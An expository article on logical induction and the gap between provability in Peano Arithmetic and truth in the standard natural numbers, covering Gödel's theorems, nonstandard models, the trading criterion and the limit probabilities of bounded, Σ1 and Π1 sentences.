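# Logical induction, provability and truth in the standard natural numbers

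## Proof, models and truth in arithmetic

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that does this. Its only mathematical evidence is a slow stream of theorems from a formal system, such as the standard axioms for arithmetic, and it revises its probabilities as they arrive. But people who wonder whether Goldbach's conjecture is true are usually wondering about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, not about what a particular list of axioms proves. Logicians have distinguished truth about these numbers from provability since about 1930, and what a logical inductor's beliefs can cover depends on how the two differ.

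### Sentences, proofs and structures

The language of arithmetic consists of 0, a successor sign (x′ is the number right after x), +, ×, =, variables, the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", and the quantifiers "for every x" and "there is an x". "x < y" is shorthand for "x + z′ = y for some z". A sentence is a formula in which a quantifier governs every variable. "Some x is even" is therefore a sentence, but "x is even" is not, because no quantifier governs x. The language is first-order because, as the lecture notes *Predicate logic* explain, its quantifiers range only over the elements of a structure, not over sets of those elements. Much of the difficulty discussed below comes from this restriction.

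A theory is a set of sentences that serve as axioms. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a formal system requires an algorithm that can determine whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A computer can therefore check any proposed proof. It can also list every theorem by running through all possible proofs, though in general it cannot determine beforehand whether a given sentence will be on the list. A theory refutes a sentence when it proves the sentence's negation.

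Symbols get their meaning from a structure, which is a collection of elements together with an interpretation of each symbol, specifying which element is 0, what + does, and so on. Truth in a structure is defined for the simplest sentences first, then for sentences built from them. An equation is true if both sides name the same element, "φ and ψ" is true if both parts are, and "for every x, φ(x)" is true if φ holds of every element. The sentence "for every x there is a y with y′ = x" is true in the integers, where 0 comes right after −1, but false in the natural numbers, where nothing comes before 0. A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true.

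The theory of graphs, one of the examples in *Predicate logic*, has a single relation, "adjacent to", and two axioms: nothing is adjacent to itself, and adjacency is symmetric. Every graph is a model. "Some two points are adjacent" is true in some graphs and false in others, so the axioms neither prove nor refute it. This isn't a problem for graph theory, because its axioms describe graphs in general, but people use the axioms of arithmetic to describe one particular structure, the natural numbers.

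### Peano Arithmetic and the natural numbers

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the usual first-order theory of addition and multiplication. A handful of its axioms fix the basics: 0 is not a successor, different numbers have different successors, every number except 0 is a successor, and addition and multiplication obey their ordinary step-by-step rules (x + 0 = x, x + y′ = (x + y)′, x × 0 = 0, x × y′ = (x × y) + x). The rest of the axioms come from the induction schema:

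φ(0) and (for every x, if φ(x) then φ(x′)) together imply φ(x) for every x.

There is one such axiom for each formula φ, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can easily recognise them. (A single axiom about all sets of numbers would be stronger. It would also be second-order.)

PA is meant to describe the standard model, N, whose elements are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on, with ordinary addition and multiplication. Every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false in N, and the set of true ones is called true arithmetic. True arithmetic, used as a set of axioms, would prove or refute every sentence of arithmetic, but nobody can use it that way because no algorithm can recognise its members.

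Two theorems of Kurt Gödel connect proof with truth. The completeness theorem was the main result of his 1929 dissertation (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kurt Gödel*). It has two equivalent formulations. The first is that a theory proves exactly the sentences that are true in all of its models. The second is that every consistent theory, meaning one that proves no contradiction, has a model. Scott Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 3* describes the idea of the proof, which is to build a model by creating an object wherever the axioms call for one. Only a contradiction already present in the axioms could block the construction. The first formulation follows from the second. Suppose a theory does not prove φ. Then adding "not φ" to it produces no contradiction, since a contradiction would give a proof of φ. So the enlarged theory has a model, and φ is false in that model.

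The first incompleteness theorem came out in 1931. In its modern form it applies to any consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic, and it provides a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. Such a sentence is independent of the theory. ("Complete" has two senses here. The 1929 theorem concerns the rules of logic, which miss nothing that holds in all models. The 1931 theorem concerns theories, which leave some sentences undecided.)

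Aaronson derives incompleteness from Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program eventually halts. If PA settled every sentence, a program could decide this by searching PA's proofs until it found a proof of either "this program halts" or "this program never halts". So PA must leave some sentence of this sort undecided. The argument assumes that PA's theorems about halting are true, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936, by a different construction, that consistency alone is enough.

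Together, the two theorems show that a sentence can be true in N and still have no proof in PA. Let φ be independent of PA. PA does not prove φ, so by the completeness theorem PA has a model in which φ is false. PA does not refute φ either, so it has another model in which φ is true. In N, φ is either true or false. If it is true, the model in which φ is false cannot be N or a copy of N with the elements renamed.

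### Building a nonstandard model

We can build a model of this kind using the compactness theorem: if every finite part of a set of sentences has a model, so does the whole set. This follows from completeness. A proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many axioms, so if the whole set were inconsistent, some finite part of it would be too, and that part would have no model.

Add a new constant c to the language, and add to PA the infinitely many axioms

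c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, c > 3, …

In any finite part of the enlarged theory, only finitely many numbers occur in the axioms about c. If k is the largest of them, N satisfies that part when c names k + 1. So every finite part has a model, and by compactness the entire theory has a model M. Every axiom of PA is true in M. M contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, as well as an element larger than all of them, so it is a nonstandard model.

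PA's theorems hold in M, so they constrain its extra elements. M contains c + 1, and it also contains c − 1, since every element except 0 is a successor. The element c − 1 is also extra, and the same argument applies to every extra element, so there is no smallest one. The elements reached from c by adding or subtracting ordinary numbers form a block ordered like the integers. The element 2c is larger than everything in this block. PA also proves that every number is even or odd, so M contains half of c (rounded down if necessary), which is smaller than everything in the block but larger than every ordinary number.

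The induction schema does not rule out c, because it covers only properties that some formula expresses. Being one of 0, 1, 2, … is a property that 0 has and that passes from each number to the next. If a formula expressed this property in M, induction would imply that every element has it, but c does not. So no formula of arithmetic picks out the ordinary numbers inside M. Stronger axioms of the same kind would not rule out such elements either. The same construction works for true arithmetic in place of PA, because N also satisfies every finite selection from that theory. The result is a nonstandard model that agrees with N on every first-order sentence. An extra element therefore need not change the truth value of any sentence of arithmetic, although in some models, discussed below, it does.

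### Bounded, Σ1, Π1 and Π2 sentences

How closely provability matches truth in N depends on the quantifiers in a sentence. The explainer *Arithmetical hierarchy if you don't read logic* starts with "2 + 1 = 1 + 2", which anyone can check by calculating. Sentences whose quantifiers are all bounded, called bounded sentences, can also be settled by calculation. For example, "There is a prime smaller than 100" takes at most a hundred checks. PA proves every true bounded sentence and refutes every false one.

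A Σ1 sentence has the form "some n has F", where F is a property that a finite calculation can check. The standard example is that a program halts, meaning that for some n, it has stopped after n steps. If the program does stop, one can write out its run as a proof in PA. So PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, but it may be unable to disprove a false one. However long a program has run without stopping, it might still stop later, and PA may have no proof that it never will.

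Π1 sentences have the form "every n has F". *Godel Diffeomorphisms* (2020) writes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 on is the sum of two primes, in this form. The two primes must be smaller than the number, so the search for them is bounded. Quanta Magazine's *How the Slowest Computer Programs Illuminate Math's Fundamental Limits* describes a Turing machine (a very simple idealised computer) with only 27 rules that tests one even number after another and halts only if it finds a counterexample. The conjecture is true exactly if that machine runs forever. PA can refute any false Π1 sentence by checking a counterexample, so showing that PA does not refute Goldbach's conjecture would establish that the conjecture is true.

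No such shortcut exists for Π2 sentences, which have the form "for every m some n has F". The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that for every m there is a pair of primes larger than m that differ by 2. *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) considers a program that takes a number and searches for a twin prime above it. When the paper appeared, the program was known to stop for inputs below 2003663613 × 2^195000 − 1, the record twin prime at the time. It is not known whether the program stops for every input. Finding a pair proves the claim only for the numbers below it, which leaves infinitely many m unchecked, and a long search that finds nothing might have succeeded if it had continued. Even a proof that the conjecture is independent of PA would not show whether it is true.

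"For every number there is a larger prime" seems to be Π2, but it can be rewritten as a Π1 sentence. Euclid's argument shows that there is always a prime above x and no larger than x! + 1, and including this bound makes the sentence Π1. Nobody has found a bound of this kind for twin primes.

### Sentences about proofs

Arithmetic can also express facts about proofs, because numbers can stand for sentences. Gödel devised a way to code sentences as numbers. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) suggests typing a sentence into a text file and reading the file as one long binary number. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a code number too. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a formula of arithmetic can express "n is the code of a proof of φ in PA". Prov(φ) is the formula "some n is the code of a proof of φ in PA".

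Prov(φ) is a Σ1 sentence. If PA proves φ, then Prov(φ) is true, and PA proves Prov(φ) too. If PA does not prove φ, then Prov(φ) is false in N, but PA may well fail to refute it.

Con(PA) is the sentence "not Prov(0 = 1)". It expresses the consistency of PA, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. Like Goldbach's conjecture, it is a Π1 sentence, and it also has a corresponding machine, which searches through all proofs in PA and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. The same construction works for stronger theories. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* cites an explicit Turing machine with 7,910 internal states whose halting cannot be decided in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, assuming ZFC is consistent.

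By the second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). Gödel constructed a sentence G for which PA proves "G if and only if not Prov(G)". If PA proved G, it would also prove Prov(G), because PA proves every true sentence of the form Prov(φ), and by the equivalence it would then prove "not G". So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true in N because it is equivalent to its own unprovability. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves "if Con(PA), then G". If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

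Even if PA could prove Con(PA), the proof would give little reassurance that PA is consistent. *The Mathematical Universe* points out in a footnote that an inconsistent theory would prove every statement, including its own consistency.

### A consistent theory with a false theorem

Let T be PA with one more axiom, "not Con(PA)". Aaronson calls T the "self-hating theory". If PA is consistent, so is T, because a contradiction in T would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. T then has a model by the completeness theorem.

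In that model some element e satisfies the formula "e is the code of a proof of 0 = 1". For each ordinary number, a calculation in PA shows that it is not the code of such a proof. So e is larger than every ordinary number, and the model is nonstandard. Aaronson imagines somebody asking how big e is. It is larger than 10^500,000 and any other figure the questioner names, and it has a successor, which is equally fictitious. Questions like these never lead to a contradiction.

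N has no such element, so "Not Con(PA)" is false there, and T is a consistent theory with a false theorem. T proves that the machine searching for a proof of 0 = 1 will halt, but the machine never halts. Since every proof in PA is also a proof in T, T also proves that T is inconsistent, although it is consistent.

A theory is sound if all its theorems are true in N. Soundness implies consistency, because no contradiction is true in any structure, but T shows that the reverse does not hold. If a consistent theory includes PA, all its Π1 theorems are true. A false one would have a counterexample among the ordinary numbers, PA would prove that it is one, and the theory would contradict itself. The Σ1 theorems of such a theory can be false, because it can prove that some number has a property while also proving, one number at a time, that 0 lacks it, 1 lacks it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia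 of Philosophy lists the absence of false Σ1 theorems as a separate condition, 1-consistency, which is stronger than consistency and weaker than soundness.

The consistency of PA concerns only strings of symbols and can be expressed by a single sentence of arithmetic, Con(PA), whereas soundness concerns truth in N, which no formula of arithmetic defines. People who believe that PA is sound usually do so because its axioms seem plainly true of the natural numbers and its rules preserve truth. Set theory can formalize part of this reasoning by constructing N as an infinite set and showing that it is a model of PA, which proves Con(PA). Both the informal argument and the set-theoretic proof rest on grounds outside PA.

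A logical inductor working from PA is given only PA's theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues compare its probability for φ to the price of a share that is worth one dollar if φ is true. The meaning of "true" here causes no difficulty when PA proves or refutes φ. But Con(PA) is true in N and false in the model that contains e. Every theorem of PA is true in both, so PA's theorems give no reason to prefer one model to the other. This raises the question of what a reasoner that is given only proofs can come to believe about N.

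## What a logical inductor computes and where its probabilities settle

The axioms of probability leave no room for a reasoner who is still waiting for proofs. They require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then this is a theorem, and "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, as it implies every theorem. Anyone who obeys the axioms must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before calculating anything. Garrabrant and colleagues use this example to explain why they do not ask for coherent probabilities from the first day. (Probabilities are coherent if they obey the axioms and give every theorem probability 1.)

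Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the axioms of probability with an argument about betting. If a person's odds break the axioms, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, on which that person loses whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem can do the same to anyone who doesn't know it. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) presents logical induction as a weaker version of the argument. The bookmaker now has to be a reasonably fast algorithm, and the reasoner fails only if the bookmaker can win unlimited amounts while risking a limited amount.

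### Theorems, prices and worlds

A logical inductor runs in steps called days. Its input is a deductive process, a program that produces finite sets of sentences D1, D2, D3, ..., each containing the one before. For PA, Dn can be the set of theorems that have a proof of at most n characters. On day n, the inductor outputs Pn, which assigns every sentence a rational number between 0 and 1. In Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, only finitely many sentences have a nonzero value on any one day, so each day's probabilities fit in a finite table.

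Each number is also the price of a share. If Pn(φ) = 0.75, traders may buy or sell shares of φ on day n for 0.75 each. A share is worth 1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, but if PA never proves or disproves φ, the share never pays out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the share separately in every "world", which is an assignment of true or false to each sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it labels everything in Dn true and treats "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" correctly.

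Unlike a structure, a world can violate the logical rules for quantifiers. On an early day, "every x has F" can be true and "7 has F" false in a plausible world. That world stops being plausible once the deductive process lists "if every x has F, then 7 has F", so the process has to list laws of logic as well as facts about numbers. In the long run, only the worlds that agree with all of PA's theorems remain plausible. If φ is independent of PA, it is true in some of these worlds and false in others.

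Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" is priced at 0.90, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 0.05, and Goldbach's conjecture at 0.98. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one of the third. It pays 3.60 and receives 1.13, for a net cost of 2.47. Once the deductive process has listed "1 + 1 = 2", the holdings are worth 3 in every plausible world where Goldbach's conjecture is true and 4 in every plausible world where it is false. The trader gains 0.53 in the first case and 1.53 in the second.

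### What counts as exploiting the prices

A trader is a program that produces a strategy on each day n, in time polynomial in n (at most n² or n⁵ steps, for example). The strategy specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a function of the prices so far, including that day's. This function must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in the number of shares traded.

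This restriction is needed because of self-reference. Arithmetic can describe the inductor's own computation, so there is a sentence χ that is true exactly when its price today is below 0.50. Buyers gain if the price is below 0.50, because χ is then true, and sellers gain otherwise. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50 would therefore profit at any price. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

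The total of everything a trader has paid, received and accumulated by day n has a value in each world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the prices if these values, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices. Levine (2026) states the same condition in *Math for AI Safety* by saying that a trader with bounded risk cannot make unbounded profit.

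A trader exploits the market only if its possible gains are unbounded and its possible losses are bounded. Suppose a trader buys one share of Goldbach's conjecture every day at 0.98. After a thousand days it is 20 ahead in the worlds where the conjecture is true and 980 behind in the worlds where it is false. If PA never settles the conjecture, both figures keep growing. Because the possible losses are unbounded, the criterion permits the trader to win.

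A trader can exploit the prices without ever owning a share that pays out. Suppose a share of Con(PA) costs 0.20 and a share of "not Con(PA)" costs 0.30, so ten shares of each cost 5. In each plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the holdings are worth 10. The trader has gained 5, although PA proves neither sentence if PA is sound. If the prices stayed there, the trader could repeat the purchase every day.

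### How to compute such prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable sequence of prices that meets the logical induction criterion. The construction starts with a single trader. Suppose the trader orders 0.7 − p shares of φ when the price is p. If the algorithm sets the price at 0.7, the trader orders nothing. If the trader instead buys shares at every price, the algorithm sets the price at 1, where a buyer cannot profit.

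When there are many sentences, the trader's order for one may depend on the prices of the others. Consistent prices can be found with a rule that raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader buys, or lowers it by the number sold, keeping the price between 0 and 1. This rule is continuous because the trader's strategy is, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so it gains in no world. The algorithm searches through rational prices until the trader's possible gain on day n is at most 1/2ⁿ, which limits the trader's total gain over all days to at most 1.

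There are infinitely many traders to defeat, so the algorithm combines them into one, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a trading firm. A program can list all the polynomial-time traders. For trader number k and each whole number b, the firm includes a copy of the trader, with weight 1/2^(k+b), that scales back its orders before it could lose more than b. The weighted copies together can therefore lose at most 2. On day n the firm uses only the first n traders, which keeps the calculation finite.

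If some trader exploited the prices and never lost more than b, its copy with budget b would make the same trades. The firm's fixed fraction of that copy's gains would be unlimited, and the other copies could lose at most 2 in total, so the firm's overall gains would be unlimited too. But the algorithm has chosen prices at which the firm never gains more than 1, so no trader can exploit them.

Oscar Cunningham points out in a comment on Yuan's article that the firm is computable but not efficiently computable. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. They use it to show that the criterion can be met, and their further results hold for any sequence of prices that meets it.

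### Buying theorems before their proofs arrive

Let φ1, φ2, φ3, ... be theorems of PA that a program can write down quickly, although their proofs may be very long. Suppose the price of φn on day n is always 0.60. A trader that buys a share of φn that day gains 0.40 once φn is proved, because the share is then worth 1 in every plausible world.

The trader cannot simply buy a share every day. Suppose the proofs arrive on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. On day 1,000 the trader would own 996 shares in sentences that still lacked a proof. In the worst plausible world all of them would be worthless, and the trader would lose nearly 600. This potential loss would keep growing, so the trader would not count as exploiting the prices.

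The trader should instead buy one share, wait for the proof, and then buy a share of whichever sentence is due that day. It never holds more than one share of an unproved sentence, so it never risks more than 0.60. After k proofs, its profit is at least 0.40k − 0.60 in every plausible world. This bound grows without limit, so the trader exploits the prices, and the criterion rules them out. The same argument rules out prices that fall below 1 − ε infinitely often, for any ε > 0. So Pn(φn) approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction. A similar argument, using a trader that sells shares, shows that the prices of an easily generated sequence of refutable sentences approach 0.

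The trader may wait a very long time for a proof. In the example, it buys φ10 on day 10, and the proof arrives on day 1,000,000,000. The criterion has no deadline, so even this trader eventually forces the prices up. The theorem guarantees that from some day on, the price of φn is close to 1 on day n itself, no matter how much later the proof comes, but it gives no useful estimate of when this begins.

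Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's growing confidence in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced true formulas faster than Hardy could prove them. Another of their examples is a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input. The theory proves "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" for each particular n, but it does not prove the general statement about all inputs. The sentences about particular inputs are easy to generate, so the inductor comes to give the nth one a probability near 1 by day n. If PA is consistent, the same is true of the sentences "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than n characters". Inferring the general statement from its instances requires a further condition, due to Haim Gaifman, that no logical inductor satisfies.

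### Convergence, and sentences that PA does not settle

The daily prices of every sentence converge. Suppose the price of φ fell below 0.40 infinitely often and rose above 0.60 infinitely often. A trader could buy a share each time the price was below 0.40 and sell it the next time the price was above 0.60. Each round would earn at least 0.20 whether or not φ is true, and the trader would never risk more than 0.40. So the prices of φ have a limit, P∞(φ).

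Since the prices are computable, P∞ is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to it. No computable bound exists on how long the guesses take to settle. If one did, a program could calculate P∞(φ) to within 0.1 and output "yes" if the result was above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. It would output "yes" for every theorem of PA and "no" for every refutable sentence, and logicians have proved that no program can do this.

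If PA does not refute φ, the limit P∞(φ) is greater than 0. To see why, suppose a trader buys one share of φ when the price first falls below 1/2, another when it first falls below 1/4, another at 1/8, and so on. The trader spends less than 1 in total, however many shares it buys. If the price falls below 1/1024, for example, it owns ten shares. Because PA does not refute φ, on every day there is a plausible world in which φ is true and each share is worth 1. If the price went to 0, the trader's profit in such worlds would have no upper limit, while in all other worlds it would lose at most 1. No such trader can exist against a logical inductor, so the price cannot go to 0. The same argument applied to "not φ" shows that P∞(φ) is less than 1 whenever PA does not prove φ.

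Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism. This trader and the previous ones react abruptly to thresholds, so the full proofs replace them with continuous approximations. Non-dogmatism applies only to the limit. If someone changed all the prices on day 23 to 0, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, since a trader could make only a limited amount from one day's mistakes.

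For Con(PA), non-dogmatism means that the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1, if PA is sound. It cannot reach 1, even though Con(PA) is then true in N. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on how complicated a sentence is. If the shortest program that prints φ has length κ (for a suitable way of writing programs), and PA does not refute φ, then

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ),

where C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. The bound is weak. For a sentence whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, it is C/2^1000.

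Logical inductors also satisfy a stronger form of non-dogmatism, which covers infinite lists of axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if a program can generate the list and the list is consistent with the base theory, the probability that the first n sentences are all true stays above a fixed positive number, however large n is. This would fail if each axiom had an independent probability of 1/2, because the probability that all of them held would be 0. ZFC proves many sentences of arithmetic that PA does not. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA gives positive probability to all of them being true together.

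### The limit as a distribution over models

Traders also force the limit to be coherent. Three facts are enough for this.

- If PA proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1. Otherwise a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day for less than it is certain to be worth.
- If PA refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0, because a trader could sell shares that are certain to be worthless.
- If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ). If the combined share were too expensive, a trader could sell it and buy one share each of φ and ψ. If it were too cheap, the trader could do the reverse. The three payments cancel in every plausible world, which leaves the difference in price as profit.

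A coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences is also a distribution over complete descriptions of arithmetic. Put all the sentences in a list. Suppose the first is Con(PA), with limit probability 0.8, and the second is the twin prime conjecture. There are four ways to label the two of them, and their probabilities might be

| | Twin prime conjecture true | Twin prime conjecture false |
|---|---|---|
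| Con(PA) true | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Con(PA) false | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The first row adds up to 0.8, as it must by the third fact. The next sentence on the list divides each of the four cases in two, and so on. A combination that PA refutes has probability 0. If we follow one branch forever, choosing "true" or "false" for each sentence and never contradicting PA, we get a complete consistent extension of PA (a consistent theory that contains PA and settles every sentence). Because the probabilities of the two parts always add up to the probability of the case they divide, they determine a single probability measure on all these branches. Gaifman proved the general result in 1964, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses it to describe the limit as a measure over the complete consistent extensions of the theory.

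By the completeness theorem, every complete consistent extension of PA has a model, and the sentences true in any model of PA form such an extension. So the measure is also a distribution over models of PA, if we count models that satisfy the same sentences as one. Yuan interprets coherent probabilities over PA as uncertainty about which of its models is the "true" natural numbers. On this interpretation, coming to believe that PA is consistent means ruling out the models in which some element codes a proof of 0 = 1.

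N is in this distribution, but only as a representative of true arithmetic. The nonstandard model built earlier from true arithmetic satisfies exactly the same sentences, so probabilities assigned to sentences cannot distinguish it from N.

Every logical inductor over PA gives true arithmetic as a whole a limiting probability of 0. Suppose the probability were some positive number δ. In a list of all the true sentences, the probability of the conjunction of the first n decreases towards δ as n grows, so one of these conjunctions, χ, has a probability below 2δ. True arithmetic would then account for more than half of the probability of χ, so a sentence φ would be true in N exactly when P∞(φ and χ) is more than half of P∞(χ). A program could compare the prices of "φ and χ" and of χ each day, and its guesses about the truth of φ would eventually settle on the right answer. Truth in N would therefore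 be limit-computable. This is impossible, because a formula of arithmetic can define anything that is limit-computable, and no formula defines truth in N.

N can have probability 0 without being ruled out, just as a dart can land on an exact point of the board even though its probability of hitting that point is 0. Every sentence true in N has a positive limit probability, as does the conjunction of any finite set of these sentences. But the same holds for every other complete consistent extension of PA, including those that contain "not Con(PA)".

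### How little the criterion fixes

For sentences that PA proves or refutes, the criterion fixes the limit of the prices but not how quickly they approach it. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives an example. For any logical inductor, let φn be a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor's price for φn on day n is below 1/2. These prices approach 1/2, for the same reason as with χ above. A second inductor, built to withstand traders with much more computing time, can have prices for φn on day n that approach 1 when φn is true and 0 when it is false. Both inductors satisfy the criterion, but their average does not, because its prices are close to 3/4 for the true sentences and 1/4 for the false ones, and a trader that buys the true ones and sells the false ones gains about 1/4 each time.

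For independent sentences the limit itself is largely open. Let φ be independent of PA and let a be any fraction strictly between 0 and 1. There is a logical inductor over PA for which P∞(φ) is exactly a. To construct it, add one more trader to the trading firm, at full weight. When the price of φ is p, this trader orders a − p shares (a negative number means that it sells). If φ is true it gains (a − p)(1 − p) on the day's trade, and if φ is false it gains −(a − p)p. Average the two outcomes, with weight a for "true" and 1 − a for "false":

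a(a − p)(1 − p) − (1 − a)(a − p)p = (a − p)².

For example, if a = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the trader buys 0.4 shares and either gains or loses 0.2. The weighted average is 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16, which is 0.4².

The algorithm sets prices at which the whole firm gains at most 1. The other members lose at most 2 between them, so the new trader never gains more than 3. This holds whether φ is true or false, since worlds of both kinds always remain plausible. The weighted average of the new trader's total gains in the two kinds of world therefore never exceeds 3 either. This average is the sum of (a − p)² over all the days so far, so it can stay bounded only if p approaches a. The new trader's losses are bounded too, because the average is never negative, and an unlimited loss in one kind of world would therefore require an unlimited gain in the other. Its losses cannot cancel out the unlimited gains of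 a trader that exploited the prices, so the earlier proof that no trader does so still works.

The same method works for any finite list of sentences. For any coherent assignment of probabilities over PA and any margin of error, some logical inductor over PA has limit probabilities within that margin for every sentence on the list. In this sense, the limits of logical inductors are dense among the coherent assignments. One coherent assignment gives probability 1 to every sentence true in N and 0 to every false one, so for any finite list of truths about the natural numbers, some logical inductor ends up at least 99% confident of each. No inductor ends up at least 99% confident of all truths at once, because it would then have to give true arithmetic a probability of at least 0.99, and that probability is 0 for every inductor. There are also far fewer inductors than coherent assignments, since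 each inductor is computed by a program and there are only countably many programs, but uncountably many coherent assignments.

To build an inductor that assigns high probability to Con(PA), a designer has to choose a target such as a = 0.99. Another designer could choose 0.01, and both inductors would satisfy the criterion equally well.

The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Early on, this ratio can exceed 1, as with 0.12/0.01 = 12, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 1. They prove that conditioning a logical inductor over PA on ψ gives a logical inductor over PA with ψ as an extra axiom. *Universal inductors* describes inductors that start with no axioms and assign probabilities to infinite strings of bits. *What are universal inductors again* explains how to turn one into an inductor over PA or ZFC by letting the bits stand for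 sentences and conditioning on those that correspond to proven theorems.

If we condition an inductor over PA on Con(PA), we get an inductor over PA + Con(PA), which is a sound theory if PA is. If we condition it on "not Con(PA)", we get an inductor over PA + not Con(PA), Aaronson's self-hating theory, and the probability it assigns to "not Con(PA)" converges to 1. If PA is consistent, that sentence is false, but no trader can exploit the error because the deductive process never produces anything that contradicts the sentence.

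## Sentences whose truth is settled by proof

A designer can build a logical inductor over PA whose limit probability for Con(PA) is 0.99, or one whose limit is 0.01. But every logical inductor over PA gives "there is a prime between 90 and 100" a limit probability of 1, because 97 is prime and PA proves the sentence. The sentence is also true in N. For a large class of sentences, PA proves all those that are true in N and disproves all those that are false.

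### Bounded sentences

PA's axioms for addition and multiplication are enough to carry out any calculation with particular numbers. For example, the rule x + y′ = (x + y)′ turns 2 + 2 into (2 + 1)′ and then into (2 + 0)″, which is 2″, or 4. PA can also refute any false equation between particular numbers. If 2 = 5, then cancelling two successor signs on each side gives 0 = 3, which contradicts the axiom that 0 is not a successor.

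A bounded quantifier abbreviates a finite list of cases. For each particular number k, PA proves that the numbers below k are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k − 1. In PA, "every x below 100 has F" is therefore equivalent to a hundred claims joined by "and", and "some x below 100 has F" is equivalent to the same claims joined by "or". So PA proves every bounded sentence that is true in N and refutes every one that is false. These sentences therefore have the same truth value in every model of PA. The extra elements of a nonstandard model are all larger than 100, so none can be a counterexample to a claim about the numbers below 100.

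The same holds for sentences about the output of a program that halts. In all these cases the limit probability is 1 if the sentence is true in N and 0 if it is false.

The inductor's probability for such a sentence may still take a long time to approach 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, if no fast method can predict the digits of π, the probability on day n of "the nth digit of π is a 7" is about 10% for large n. The probability of that sentence goes to 0 or 1 only later, as the deductive process gets far enough to include a calculation of the digit.

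### Σ1 sentences and their negations

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, but it may not refute every false one. It refutes "some even number is odd", for example, because it has a general proof that no even number is odd. For other false Σ1 sentences, it may only be able to rule out the numbers one at a time.

If PA is sound, the limit probabilities are as follows.

| | True in N | False in N |
|---|---|---|
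| Bounded | 1 | 0 |
| Σ1 | 1 | 0 if PA refutes it, otherwise strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Π1 | 1 if PA proves it, otherwise strictly between 0 and 1 | 0 |

A Σ1 sentence with a limit probability of 0.3 must be false, because a true one would have a limit of 1. Similarly, if the limit for Goldbach's conjecture is 0.7, the conjecture is true. Anyone who knew the exact limits could therefore tell whether any Σ1 or Π1 sentence is true. But the inductor's own probabilities still converge to 0.3 and 0.7, and watching them doesn't settle the question, because a probability that has stayed near 0.3 for a billion days can still rise to 1 if a proof arrives later.

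### Proofs of nonstandard length

"PA proves 0 = 1" is the negation of Con(PA). If PA is consistent, this Σ1 sentence is false but PA cannot refute it, and its limit probability is some positive number p.

For every ordinary number n, PA refutes "PA has a proof of 0 = 1 with at most n characters", so that sentence has limit probability 0 and contributes nothing to p. In the distribution over models, p is the total probability of the models in which some nonstandard element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls such an element a "monster" proof and points out that it corresponds to no real derivation, because a derivation is a finite list of formulas and its code is an ordinary number.

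These models affect every belief about what PA can prove. PA proves that if it has a proof of 0 = 1, it has a proof of every sentence, so Prov(φ) has a limit probability of at least p for every φ. If p is 0.05, the inductor gives "1 + 1 = 3" a limit probability of 0 but gives "PA proves 1 + 1 = 3" a limit probability of 0.05. No sentence of the form Prov(φ) can have a limit of 0, because PA would have to refute it. By proving that any sentence is unprovable, PA would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

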